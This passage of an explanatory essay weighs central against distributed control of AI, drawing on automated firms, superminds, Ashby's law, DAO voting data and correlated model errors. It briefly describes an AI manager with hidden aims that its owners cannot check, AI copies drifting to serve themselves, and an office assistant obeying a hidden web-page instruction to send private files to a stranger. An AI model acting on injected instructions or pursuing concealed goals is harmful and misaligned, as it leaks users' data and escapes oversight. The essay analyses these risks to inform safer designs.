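A company might use copying this way before any government does. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a future Google in which AI does every job. He calls its central system mega-Sundar, after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of it replace all 30,000 middle managers, plan each product, review each code change and answer customers' messages. The copies specialise, and mega-Sundar then absorbs what each has learned, perhaps by editing its own weights. It might therefore have all the information its copies had seen, while the human Pichai depends on summaries and dashboards.

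Patel expects this to solve the principal-agent problem, in which people who act for someone else tend to pursue their own ends. He also expects it to let successful companies reproduce. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market because they are made of people, who can't be copied. An AI firm could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that had worked well together, for the price of the computing power.

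Patel gives only a 25% chance of firms working roughly like this, and he doesn't think one firm would inevitably take over the economy. Firms need an outside check on whether their internal plans are any good, and they currently get it from profits and losses. A firm with no competitors would lose much of that information, and its plans could drift from what customers want.

He also notes that the principal-agent problem would get worse at the top. The AI managers would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would know about as much as they do now. The firm would no longer have disloyal employees, but its owners would depend on a single mind they could hardly check. If that mind had aims of its own, its copies would probably share them, and nobody lower down would be in a position to object.

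Such a firm would be very different from the companies in the data, but the data also suggest one way it might arise. Only 8% of the disappearances that Daepp and colleagues counted were bankruptcies or liquidations, while 45% were mergers and acquisitions. A high death rate among companies is therefore compatible with one company that keeps buying the rest.

### Agency moving up to a supermind

In essays from July and September 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge went further than Patel and asked whether separate minds would survive. He calls the argument highly speculative. Human brains can exchange information only slowly, through speech and writing, so each person needs a full set of abilities, including the ability to choose goals. AI systems could send each other their internal states directly and borrow skills as a program borrows code from a library. A mind that can borrow skills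 needs fewer of its own, so Millidge expects many minds to become narrow specialists.

He compares this to the evolution of animals. A liver cell has lost the ability to live and reproduce alone, but the animal it belongs to can do both. Similarly, specialised minds might lose the power to own resources or set their own objectives, and that power would pass to a "supermind" made up of them. There could be several superminds, but they might merge into a singleton if joining one were always better than staying out.

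How far this would go depends on whether strategy stealing holds and how large the internalisation gap is. Strategy stealing is the claim that a more intelligent agent can do whatever a less intelligent one can, and more. If that is true, and extra intelligence takes few resources, the more intelligent agent always wins. The internalisation gap is whatever benefit independent minds provide that a supermind could not reproduce inside itself. The relief agency might try to match the variety of 100 independent sites by running 100 simulated managers with different opinions. If these did just as well, the gap would be zero, and nobody would gain anything by leaving the real managers independent.

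A world like this could look very diverse, so Millidge proposes a test of whether its members are really individuals. A mind is sovereign over some feature of itself if no other mind could change that feature. Today's language models fail the test because their operators can rewrite both the text they work from and their weights. People mostly pass it, since the relief agency can give a nurse orders but can't directly make her agree with them.

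The loss of sovereignty matters for lock-in because opposition has to start in somebody's mind. A dictator who can only punish people still has to worry about what they privately want. If he can choose their preferences, as in Forethought's example, the army will not defect and the next generation will not change its mind. That would remove more of the usual causes of a regime's collapse than surveillance could.

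### What could stop it

Millidge himself raises several of the main objections, including one from ecology. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, but no single species has replaced the others. When a species becomes very common, others have more to gain from eating, infecting or avoiding it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Likewise, rivals would have the most to gain from finding weaknesses in an AI system that ran most of the world, and all its copies would probably share those weaknesses. But the objection fails if intelligence is an advantage against every rival at once, as it largely was for humans against other large animals.

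Coalitions are another obstacle. Suppose one AI system has 30% of the world's military and economic power, and ten others have 7% each. The leader is more than four times as strong as any rival, but any five rivals together can outmatch it. Millidge distinguishes between being more powerful than any one rival and being more powerful than all of them combined. The rivals do have to act in time and trust each other more than they trust the leader's offers. Better communication would help them, but it would also help the leader manage its own forces.

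Strategy stealing has weaknesses too. Intelligence uses energy and computing power, and beyond some point the benefits of more intelligence may not justify the resources. Some strategies also depend on who uses them. For example, someone cleverer than the American president could issue the same orders, but nobody would obey them. This limits how quickly a superior mind could displace existing rulers, but it offers less protection once that mind holds the office.

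Another problem is that a copy will slowly drift from the original if it keeps learning. It may start to serve itself, which Millidge compares to cancer. Stopping it from learning would keep it loyal, but its knowledge would go out of date. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would have the original check its successors, but after a few centuries it would be judging systems and events that it was never trained to understand. A chain of checkers, each approving the next, might cope with this, but small errors at each step could add up.

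Distance would slow central control if people settled other stars. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest one, so a colony there would have to make most of its own decisions. People on Earth can't count on distance for protection, because light could travel between any two cities in less than a tenth of a second, and European empires once governed colonies despite delays of months. Forethought thinks star systems could be so easy to defend that whoever settled them first would keep them indefinitely, so distance between stars might even help make control permanent.

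### The premises that matter most

The most important premise is the absence of outside rivals, and history offers little evidence about it because no state has ever ruled the world. Ciliberti suspects that large empires usually fell to rare outside shocks such as invasions or climate crises, but he infers this from how well a simple growth model fits the data, without counting the causes. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on Scheffer's study, says in the Washington State University release that shocks are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is a partial test because it kept most foreigners out. The shogunate lasted from 1603 to 1868, close to the average for an empire, and fell 15 years after American warships arrived, which is consistent with both Ciliberti's view and Kohler's.

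Computers already copy files almost perfectly, so there is good evidence that a regime could keep an AGI's weights unchanged for as long as it maintained the machines. But there is no comparable evidence that anybody could confirm what goal those weights contain, or that the goal would survive centuries of learning. Forethought says that AI-enforced treaties would need advances in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. A regime would need the same advances to lock in its own values, though it could lock in the wrong ones by accident without them.

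Evidence on the internalisation gap is mixed. Millidge used to expect specialised AI systems to win out, but he now says he was wrong, because large general models have become more dominant in recent years as they have improved. Biology points the other way, since bacteria still live everywhere, including inside animals, hundreds of millions of years after animals first appeared. The experiments with AI teams don't settle the question, because one operator owned all the agents in each team and could have rewritten any of them.

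Rulers' desire to keep power is the easiest assumption to accept. In the *AGI and Lock-in* scenario, though, they would also have to agree on what to preserve and trust a machine they could not later overrule. Some would surely refuse, because a constitution that binds everyone forever would bind them too. Others might accept if they feared their successors more than the machine.

A regime can do lasting damage even if it is temporary. Forethought gives the example of the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Popes lost the power to order such crusades long ago, but the sect did not recover.

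## What is the case for distributing control?

If the danger is an allocator that nobody can refuse, one remedy is to have no single allocator. In a distributed design, no member holds all the computation, information or authority. Supporters claim that such networks work better than centrally run ones and are safer for the people in them. These claims need separate evidence, because a network can work very well for the few people who direct it without being safe for the others in it.

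### Heylighen's reply to his critics

Heylighen saw the global brain as part of a superorganism, a society so closely connected that it behaves like one living thing. Many readers took this for disguised totalitarianism. He answered them in March 2000 in *The superorganism*, on Principia Cybernetica Web.

Heylighen argued that the Soviet economy was nothing like an organism, because it lacked feedback. Planners sent out orders with little regard for what happened next, and they could never work out how many left shoes people needed. The lack of feedback explains the waste in Soviet planning but not the brutality of Soviet rule, which Heylighen blamed on rulers who wanted to keep their power and privileges. A modern allocator could have plenty of feedback and still serve such rulers. The relief agency checks every delivery the next day, and it could use the same checks to see which sites had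 disobeyed.

Heylighen also argued that organisations depend on each other more as they specialise, which makes it harder for any of them to dominate the rest, and that the new constraints would fall mainly on would-be dictators and robber barons. This is plausible when organisations depend on each other about equally, as two sites do when they trade filters for trucks. It is much less plausible when a site depends on a hub, because the hub can cut off the site with little harm to itself.

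He treated the Borg as a separate fear, that of a collective with no ruler where everybody thinks and acts alike. He argued that such a collective would be inefficient because uniform members cope badly with a changing world. He based this on a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the theorem in 1956. It concerns regulators, meaning anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances.

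Hot weather, power cuts and open doors can warm the vaccine refrigerator at site 12 by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 12, so there are 12 possible disturbances. The refrigerator has three settings, which lower the temperature by 2, 6 or 10 degrees. If the nurse always picks the best setting, the refrigerator ends up 1 degree too cold, exactly right, 1 degree too warm or 2 degrees too warm. No way of using the three settings can reduce the number of possible outcomes below four.

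Under any one setting, 12 different disturbances lead to 12 different final temperatures, so each temperature can occur only once per setting. With three settings, at most three disturbances can therefore lead to the same temperature, and the 12 disturbances must produce at least 12/3 = 4 final temperatures. In general, a regulator with *R* responses to *D* kinds of disturbance leaves at least *D*/*R* kinds of outcome. A cooler with 12 suitable settings could keep the vaccines at exactly the right temperature.

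Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Heylighen and his colleague Cliff Joslyn, gives a fuller version:

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*.

Here *V* is variety, measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, and *E* is the outcomes. *K* is buffering, which absorbs disturbances without anyone choosing a response. If better insulation reduced the refrigerator's 12 disturbances to six, the minimum number of outcomes would fall from four to two.

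Heylighen and Joslyn warn that people often quote the law without *K*, which is not true in general. For example, a bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Dewhurst's *The Status of Requisite Variety* (1991) calls the law a limited tautology and argues that treating it as a general truth can make designers miss other ways to control a system. For a relief network, a month of spare stock might help more than another dozen emergency plans.

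### Does the law count against a central allocator?

The law limits what a regulator with few responses can do, and it applies equally to one allocator and to 100 independent sites. Suppose 12 kinds of emergency can strike a site. If all 100 sites are independent but have learned the same three responses, each will be left with at least four kinds of outcome. An allocator that can send four kinds of specialist team, each with three responses of its own, has 12 responses and could in principle hold the outcome to one kind. The central network does better in this example because its members are more varied. The law is therefore an argument against the Borg's uniformity, but not against an allocator with diverse specialists.

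Central authority has more difficulty with information, because a regulator has to know which disturbance has occurred, and one person can take in only so much, however many people obey. *Ashby Ch 11*, an online condensation of the chapter on the law of requisite variety, includes Ashby's remark that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to one man-power.

If each of the 100 sites independently faces one of 12 emergencies every day, there are 12¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 358 bits of variety. A ruler who picks one of three orders and sends it to every site can remove at most 1.6 of those bits. But 358 bits is about 45 letters of ordinary computer text, which a machine could receive and answer in an instant. An AI allocator would therefore have much less difficulty than a dictator did, provided the reports are accurate and a list of 12 emergencies is good enough.

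Heylighen concluded that a superorganism should give its members as much freedom to decide as possible. Freedom is one way to produce variety, and may be the best in the long run, since free people try things that a planner would reject. But Ashby's theorem doesn't establish this argument, which is about where new ideas come from.

Ashby's chapter ends by showing that if a regulator can hold an outcome at any target despite all disturbances, whoever sets the target has complete control of the outcome. This should worry the members of any well-run network, because a relief network with a response to every emergency could feed every district or reliably starve one. A greater variety of responses makes the network more capable, which is dangerous if only one person can choose its goals.

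### Has the world become freer?

Heylighen thought the superorganism would continue existing trends towards freedom, individualism, democracy and decentralisation. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) provides data on the democratic part of this claim. It comes from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which gathers ratings from thousands of experts. The institute's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines free elections with civil liberties and checks on the government. The world average depends on how much weight each country gets.

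| Weight given to each country | Peak year | Fall from peak to 2025 | 2025 level compared with the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2012 | 10% | Same as 1995 |
| By population | 2003 | 30% | Same as 1978 |
| By size of economy | 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

By the end of 2025 the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. The share of people living in autocracies had risen from 50% in 2005 to 74%, and the number of countries becoming more autocratic had risen from 12 to 44.

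Heylighen wrote when two of these measures were near their peak. His description of the past was fair, since democracy had spread widely from the mid-1970s. But the trend didn't continue over the next 25 years, even though the internet connected billions more people. The data do not show that closer connection caused the decline. They also leave out much of what Heylighen meant by freedom, such as a wider choice of jobs and goods. Still, they are strong evidence that a more connected world does not automatically become more democratic.

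In a later interview for H+ Magazine, Goertzel pressed Heylighen on whether people could lose freedom without noticing. Heylighen expected the global brain to offer ranked suggestions, as a search engine does, so people would have as much or as little freedom as they wanted. Goertzel replied that people can't be conscious of everything that influences them. He suspected they would be less free under a well-organised system with its own goals than in a fairly chaotic environment, even if they felt just as free. Heylighen answered that culture already shapes nearly all our beliefs without our noticing. A global brain could record the reasons for its advice, which would make that advice easier to question than a custom.

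That answer depends on who can read the record. Heylighen acknowledged that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has ranked something highly for its own benefit. Goertzel brought up the writer David Brin's idea of sousveillance, in which ordinary people can watch the governments and companies that watch them. In the relief network, the manager of site 12 could see the stocks and assignments of all 100 sites. The allocator could still favour some sites unfairly, but managers could use the records to prove it.

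### Sharing skills but not aims

Later proposals are more specific about what they distribute. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of AI agents that keep learning while they work and pass skills to each other. The agents would run on edge devices, small computers near the source of their data, such as those in phones, cameras and robots.

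Federated learning already trains AI on many devices at once. Each device learns from its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which usually merges them into a single model. In the newer design, each agent has its own model and its own objectives. When a rescue robot meets an unfamiliar task, it queries other agents for similar skills. One might send a mask, which specifies the parts of a neural network to use for a given task. The robot starts from this skill and improves it with its own experience. This works only if both agents have the same underlying network.

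If some agents fail, most of the collective's knowledge should survive. One agent's mistake should do less harm than a mistake by a single model in charge of everything. Soltoggio and colleagues themselves mention the Borg, and they propose independent agents with possibly different goals as a key safeguard. In TNW's *Scientists think ‘collective AI’ will resemble Star Trek’s Borg* (2024), Soltoggio calls this "a democracy of AI agents" and contrasts it with armies of AI systems that follow orders.

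Calling the design a democracy is an overstatement, because each agent has its own objectives but people choose them. If one company supplied most of the agents, it could give them all the same aim. Sharing methods could also make the agents more alike. If every robot copies the same best method, the collective loses some of the variety that was supposed to protect it.

The collective might need hubs as well. Soltoggio and colleagues compare these to the search engines and data centres that help people find information on the internet. *Node Learning* (2026) goes further in avoiding a centre by having devices exchange what they have learned with others they happen to meet. Such a network could grow to millions of devices without central coordination. But most current systems for learning on edge devices still send their models to a server to be combined, according to a project description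 on CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

### Specialists with deliberate limits

A second approach is to distribute abilities and permissions. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes that developers build systems from specialised agents and limit what each one can know and do.

Suppose an office assistant can read private files, open any web page and send messages to anyone. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to send the files to a stranger, the assistant might obey it. Hyland and colleagues would divide these powers among several agents. One agent could read the web without access to the files, while another handled the files but could not contact outsiders. More generally, they would separate planning from execution, and proposing actions from approving them. Narrow agents should also be easier to test, because a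 tester can list everything each agent may receive, produce and use.

These limits have drawbacks. A system of specialists may have less general ability than one large model with the same computing power, and some tasks, such as open-ended research, are hard to divide. Useful skills can also be impossible to separate from dangerous ones, since relief work and fraud both involve planning and persuasion. A group of simple agents may behave in ways that nobody predicted from the individual agents, although inspectors could at least read the messages between them.

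Even a distributed network needs an orchestrator to assign work, and Hyland and colleagues warn that one with unlimited information and authority would recreate the single powerful system they want to avoid. They suggest narrowing the orchestrator's mandate, publishing the rules for assigning tasks, having several orchestrators check each other, and referring critical decisions to humans. In the relief network, the routing program would have data on stocks and roads but not on which managers had criticised the agency, and a different body would control fuel. This would make it harder to punish a manager by giving them bad assignments or to cut a site off.

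However, the limits apply to the agents, not to their owner. If the relief agency owned all the specialists, it could change their permissions overnight. Hyland and colleagues suggest that different parties could own different agents. For the people in the network, divided ownership probably matters more than the number of agents.

### Institutions that check each other

Evans and colleagues would distribute the power to review decisions. They propose that governments use AI to check the AI systems of private companies and other branches of government, and that companies use AI to check the government's systems. A labour department might use it to look for discrimination in a company's hiring software, and a court might use it to test whether the government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Without AI of their own, they say, financial regulators would have to rely on business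 graduates with Excel spreadsheets to investigate AI trading platforms.

Evans and colleagues model distributed control on institutions such as courts, where the judge, the lawyers and the jury have separate roles regardless of who fills them. Today's developers mostly train AI by having people correct it, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt this can work for billions of agents, but think rules about roles might.

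How well the checks work depends on how independent the checkers are. Suppose three auditors each miss a certain kind of abuse 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they all use the same company's model and have the same blind spots, they could all miss it up to 20% of the time. Auditors also need access to the records and someone with the power to act on what they find. Human checks can fail too. Nord and colleagues judge that legislative constraints on the American president lost a third of their strength in 2025.

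Polycentric governance divides the power to make, enforce and review rules among several partly independent centres with overlapping authority. The idea is closely associated with the American political economist Elinor Ostrom, whose 1990 book *Governing the Commons* examined how people manage shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey were fighting over the best places to fish. They agreed on a list of places, drew lots for them each September and moved along one place every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. Fishers had a strong reason to keep others out when their turn came, and no ministry had to assign the places.

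A polycentric system adds other centres of authority around local arrangements like this one. In the relief network, district councils could own the local stocks and the national agency could run the heavy trucks, while an auditor and a court answered to neither. The overlap would cost money, because two bodies might store the same filters or argue about who was in charge of a road. But if the agency stopped site 12's fuel, the site could ask the council for supplies and the court for a ruling.

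| Proposal | What it distributes | What one party might still control |
|---|---|---|
| Soltoggio and colleagues | Learning and objectives | The hubs, and the objectives of the agents it supplies |
| Hyland and colleagues | Abilities, data and permissions | The orchestrator, or all the agents |
| Evans and colleagues | The power to review decisions | The AI models that the reviewers use |
| Polycentric governance | The power to make and enforce rules | A resource that every centre needs, such as fuel |

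None of these designs distributes everything, so a network could adopt one of them and still have a powerful centre.

### The safety case for a central authority

Distributing control can also make the world more dangerous. Goldfarb, who thinks AI may well decentralise power, warns that it could make cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns and advanced weapons available to more people. Highly personalised content could divide people further into groups that no longer share the same information, as social media may already have done.

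Giving more organisations control of a dangerous tool can increase the risk of misuse, even if each is less likely to misuse it. Suppose one agency holds an AI tool that could help somebody start an epidemic, and has a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year. If 1,000 organisations held it instead, each acting independently and 100 times less likely to misuse it, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With 10,000 holders, it would be about 63%.

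Mistakes may also be harder to undo than in a central system, whose operator can withdraw a faulty version everywhere at once. Soltoggio and colleagues recognise that a harmful skill could spread through their collective before people could intervene, and that shutting down some agents might not get rid of it. It might also be unclear who was responsible. The researchers hope that one agent could discover a defence against a new cyberattack and pass it to all the others, but an attack could spread in the same way. Agents could test new skills before adopting them, though this would slow down the sharing that makes the collective useful.

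Bostrom thinks a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could solve coordination problems that independent powers might never solve. His argument doesn't depend on anyone being malicious. Suppose ten relief sites draw on the same underground water. A new pump gives its owner 5 extra units of water now but takes 1 unit from each of the ten sites later. Each site gains 4 units by installing a pump, whatever the others do. But if all ten install one, each gains 5 units and loses 10. A single authority could prevent that loss by banning the pumps.

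In an arms race, two states might both prefer to test powerful AI for a year before using it, but each may skip the tests for fear that the other will. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would have happened if people had been able to make nuclear weapons easily at home. He argues that a civilisation with such a technology would need extremely effective policing and, for some dangers, effective global governance. He also acknowledges that these powers could support a tyranny.

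### How much needs a central authority?

Ostrom's work shows that people can sometimes solve these problems without a ruler, though she also described Turkish fisheries where users failed to agree. Alanya, where they did agree, had only about 100 fishers, who could see each other's boats, and a broken rule meant that someone lost a day's catch. States in an AI race would also be few, which helps, but they might be able to hide what they were doing, and the first serious breach could be a disaster.

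Treaties have a mixed record. In 1987 countries agreed to cut production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and production fell dramatically without a world government. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly built up an enormous programme to make them. Independent powers can cooperate on a serious danger, but they need a way to catch cheats, and perhaps nobody has one for some uses of AI.

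The epidemic calculation leaves out some dangers of central authority because it includes how often someone misuses the tool but not how much damage each holder could do. With 1,000 holders, the expected number of misuses is ten times as high as with one agency. Central control is therefore safer only if the agency's misuse would do less than ten times as much harm as a small holder's. That may well be true of a tool for making a virus, because a small group could release one as easily as a government. It is much less likely for software that allocates fuel, because a national agency could use it to control everyone who needs to drive, while a single depot could do little harm with it.

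Creating the authority could be dangerous too. If governments expect one power to end up supreme, they have another reason to race for that position and skip safety tests. A world body created by agreement might avoid this, but states would first have to solve the same kind of coordination problem that the body was meant to solve.

Bostrom's examples support strong authority over weapons and a few other dangerous technologies more than they support central allocation of ordinary work. In the relief network, one national body could have the power to close a contaminated reservoir, and a court could reverse its orders. That body would not need to control the sites' fuel, budgets and jobs as well.

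## Do distributed systems stay distributed?

A network with many members can still be centralised if one company supplies all their software or a few people can rewrite the network's rules. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of concentration on blockchains, cites earlier research that divides such systems into eight layers, from hardware to governance.

Five layers cover most of what matters in a network of people and machines: the computing hardware, the underlying AI model, the data, the authority to change the rules, and the ability to leave. Each can be central or dispersed regardless of the others. A dictator could run his government on thousands of computers in different cities. The members of a club could all use one company's AI and still elect their committee and resign when they liked.

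The trading version of the relief network looks distributed because it has no allocator, but its 100 sites could all rent their AI agents from the same company because it is the cheapest.

| Layer | In the trading network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Sites own phones and laptops, but the AI runs in the company's data centres | Central |
| AI model | All 100 sites use the same one | Central |
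| Data | Each site keeps its own records, but the company may see whatever the site's agents send it | Mixed |
| Authority to change the rules | Sites make their own agreements, but donors choose the funding formula and the company sets the terms for using its AI | Mixed |
| Ability to leave | A site that drops a trading partner keeps its stock, trucks and income, but replacing the AI takes time | Mostly dispersed |

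The company assigns no tasks, but it could raise its prices or cut off a site's AI. The harm would depend on how easily the site could find another supplier.

### Who holds the votes

The best evidence on whether authority stays dispersed comes from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. These are groups, many of them in finance, whose members vote with tokens they can buy and sell. A program on a blockchain (a record that many computers keep and check together) can carry out the result. Most DAOs give each token one vote, and holders can usually delegate their votes.

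Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, started with all 7,864 organisations on the voting platform Tally. They removed tests, duplicates and groups whose tokens they could not match to market data, which left 54. For 52 of these, they could see how many votes each delegate held on 5 October 2026. In the median organisation, the largest delegate had 42% of the delegated votes, the five largest had 89% and the ten largest had 98%.

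They also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared voting shares. The index is 1 if one delegate has every vote and 1/*N* if *N* delegates have equal shares. The median was 0.25, the same as for four delegates with equal shares.

Low turnout makes a large share of the votes more powerful. In the median organisation, the votes cast on recent proposals averaged about 4% of all tokens. A delegate with 42% of the delegated votes would win a simple majority unless the other delegates cast more than about 72% of their votes against it. Many DAOs also require a quorum, a minimum number of votes for a decision to count. Madhwal and colleagues could calculate whether the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone for 38 organisations, and in 24 of them it could.

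These figures describe accounts, and one person may control several accounts. They also don't show that large delegates work together or abuse their position. The largest delegate's share varied widely, from 5% to 100%. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found similar variation among three well-known DAOs. One delegate held half the delegated votes at ENS, while it took 13 delegates to pass half at Compound and 16 at Uniswap.

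Other samples give similar results. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) found that large voters controlled 76.2% of the voting power in decisions. The study covered 342 DAOs and counted anyone with more than 5% of the votes on a proposal as a large voter, according to *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025). Turnout averaged 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations.

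Most of this evidence comes from snapshots, so it doesn't show that authority was widely dispersed and then became concentrated. Many DAOs were unequal from the start because their founders and early investors received large allocations of tokens.

### How members give their votes away

Votes can also become more concentrated without anyone seizing them. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries. One of them, Curve, runs a cryptocurrency exchange. Its token holders get the most votes and the largest share of the profits if they lock up their tokens for four years. Many want the profits without the wait, so they use an intermediary called Convex. It locks up the tokens, passes on the profits minus a fee, and gives the holders substitute tokens that they can sell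 at any time. Convex keeps the votes, which gave it 53% of the voting power at Curve. Similar intermediaries had 57% at Angle and 65% at Balancer.

The relief sites might do the same. If they had to vote on 40 rule changes a month, many would let a consulting firm vote for them, and after a few years the firm might control the rules.

Curve's locking rule was meant to stop people from buying votes for a single ballot. Balietti and colleagues report that in 2024 a large holder known as Humpy built up enough tokens at Compound to pass a proposal directing 30% of Compound's reserves to a vault Humpy controlled. In Pahari and colleagues' sample, none of the DAOs that require locking had been attacked by someone buying votes in this way. Other remedies have also had mixed results.

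| Remedy | Purpose | Result or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Registering to vote | Keep out tokens that should not vote, such as those in the treasury | On average, only 21% of eligible tokens were registered |
| Locking up tokens | Stop people buying votes for one ballot | No such attacks, but intermediaries gained most of the votes in three DAOs |
| Delegation | Give small holders a voice without much work | Votes often became more concentrated |
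| Splitting one holder's votes among several delegates | Avoid building up a few large delegates | Only 0x allowed it, and delegation there did not concentrate votes |
| Elected council, one vote per member | Stop votes growing with wealth | Seven people made the decisions in each of two DAOs |
| High quorum | Stop a small group deciding for everyone | In 11 of Madhwal and colleagues' 54 DAOs, the quorum exceeded all the delegated votes |
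| Delay before a decision takes effect | Give members time to find a mistake or an attack | Works only if someone has the power to cancel the decision |

The 0x result is encouraging, but it is a single case. Under each of these remedies, a richer member can still buy more votes. The relief network could give each site one vote instead, because it knows who its members are. A DAO with anonymous members would have trouble doing this, since one person could open 1,000 accounts.

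Balietti and colleagues consider letting AI agents vote according to their owners' stated preferences as another remedy. Agents don't tire of reading proposals, so turnout could rise sharply. But people might trust the agents too much and stop updating those preferences. If most members used the same agent, its developer could also gain more influence than any delegate has now.

### A hundred sites with one model

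A shared model can harm a network even if its owner never misuses it. Suppose the AI at each of 100 relief sites makes a serious mistake, such as ordering the wrong medicine, on 5% of days. An average of five sites will err each day, but how the mistakes are spread over time depends on whether they are independent.

Suppose each of 100 sites has a 5% chance of making a mistake on any given day. If the sites fail independently, the chance that all of them get through a day without a mistake is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Some site is in trouble almost every day, but its neighbours can help. If the sites instead use copies of one model that always fail together, nothing goes wrong on 95% of days, but on the other 5% all 100 sites err at once and none can help the others.

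Suppose the network fails on any day when more than 20 sites err. The table shows how often it would fail if the sites were divided equally between several models. Each model errs on 5% of days, independently of the others, and when it does, all its sites err too.

| Arrangement | More than 20 sites err |
|---|---|
| One model for all 100 sites | 1 day in 20 |
| Two models, 50 sites each | 1 day in 10 |
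| Five models, 20 sites each | 1 day in 44 |
| Ten models, 10 sites each | 1 day in 87 |
| 100 independent sites | 1 day in about 50 million |

A network with two models fails more often than a network with one, because a mistake by either model is enough to cause a failure, though each failure usually affects only half the sites. Even a network with ten models is far less safe than one with 100 independent sites.

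Real copies don't always fail together, because they receive different information. A model that misjudges icy roads will do no harm at a site on the coast. Statisticians describe such partial dependence with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if mistakes are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If every pair of sites has the same correlation, the share of sites that err varies from day to day as much as it would with

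*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent sites. For 100 sites and a correlation of only 0.1, this is about nine. A fairly small common weakness can therefore remove most of the protection that large numbers seem to offer.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, including many at hospitals and airlines. The machines had separate owners around the world, but CrowdStrike could change the software on all of them.

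### Do different models think alike?

Buying AI from several companies helps only if their models make different mistakes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested the related question of whether models give different answers when there are many good ones. They chose 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and had 25 models answer each one 50 times, at settings meant to encourage variety.

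A computer turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Pairs of unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the request was for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

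Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers exaggerate the effect. Two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. In the original data, pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8. Some convergence therefore remains, but less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests. Jiang and colleagues describe that comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

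Both studies found that models often compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues found the comparison in 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study collected a usable set of human answers, so it is unclear whether 25 people would have been more original. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the right prompt can make answers less repetitive. For example, asking a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, though it did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

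*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, a follow-up from October 2026, tested 23 models in 13 languages and generally found the effect across all of them. Differences between languages depended much more on how well a model handled a language than on features of the language itself.

For a relief network, shared mistakes matter much more than similar metaphors. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues measured shared mistakes across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their mistakes were random, they would agree only a third of the time on a question with four options. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A network that buys from ten suppliers may therefore get fewer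 than ten independent opinions.

### Few providers, with open models close behind

A few companies serve a very large number of people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Alphabet announced the following month that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. These figures show how many people a change at just two companies could affect. They aren't market shares, and they can't be added because they cover different periods and many people use both services.

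Users have an alternative in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best are some months behind the leading closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Because open models lag the best closed ones by only some months, site 12 could switch to an open model if an AI company cut it off and still have roughly what the best closed models offered earlier in the year. It would need to buy or rent powerful computers, but several firms could provide them. This supports Goldfarb's expectation that access to AI will spread, at least while developers keep publishing their models' weights.

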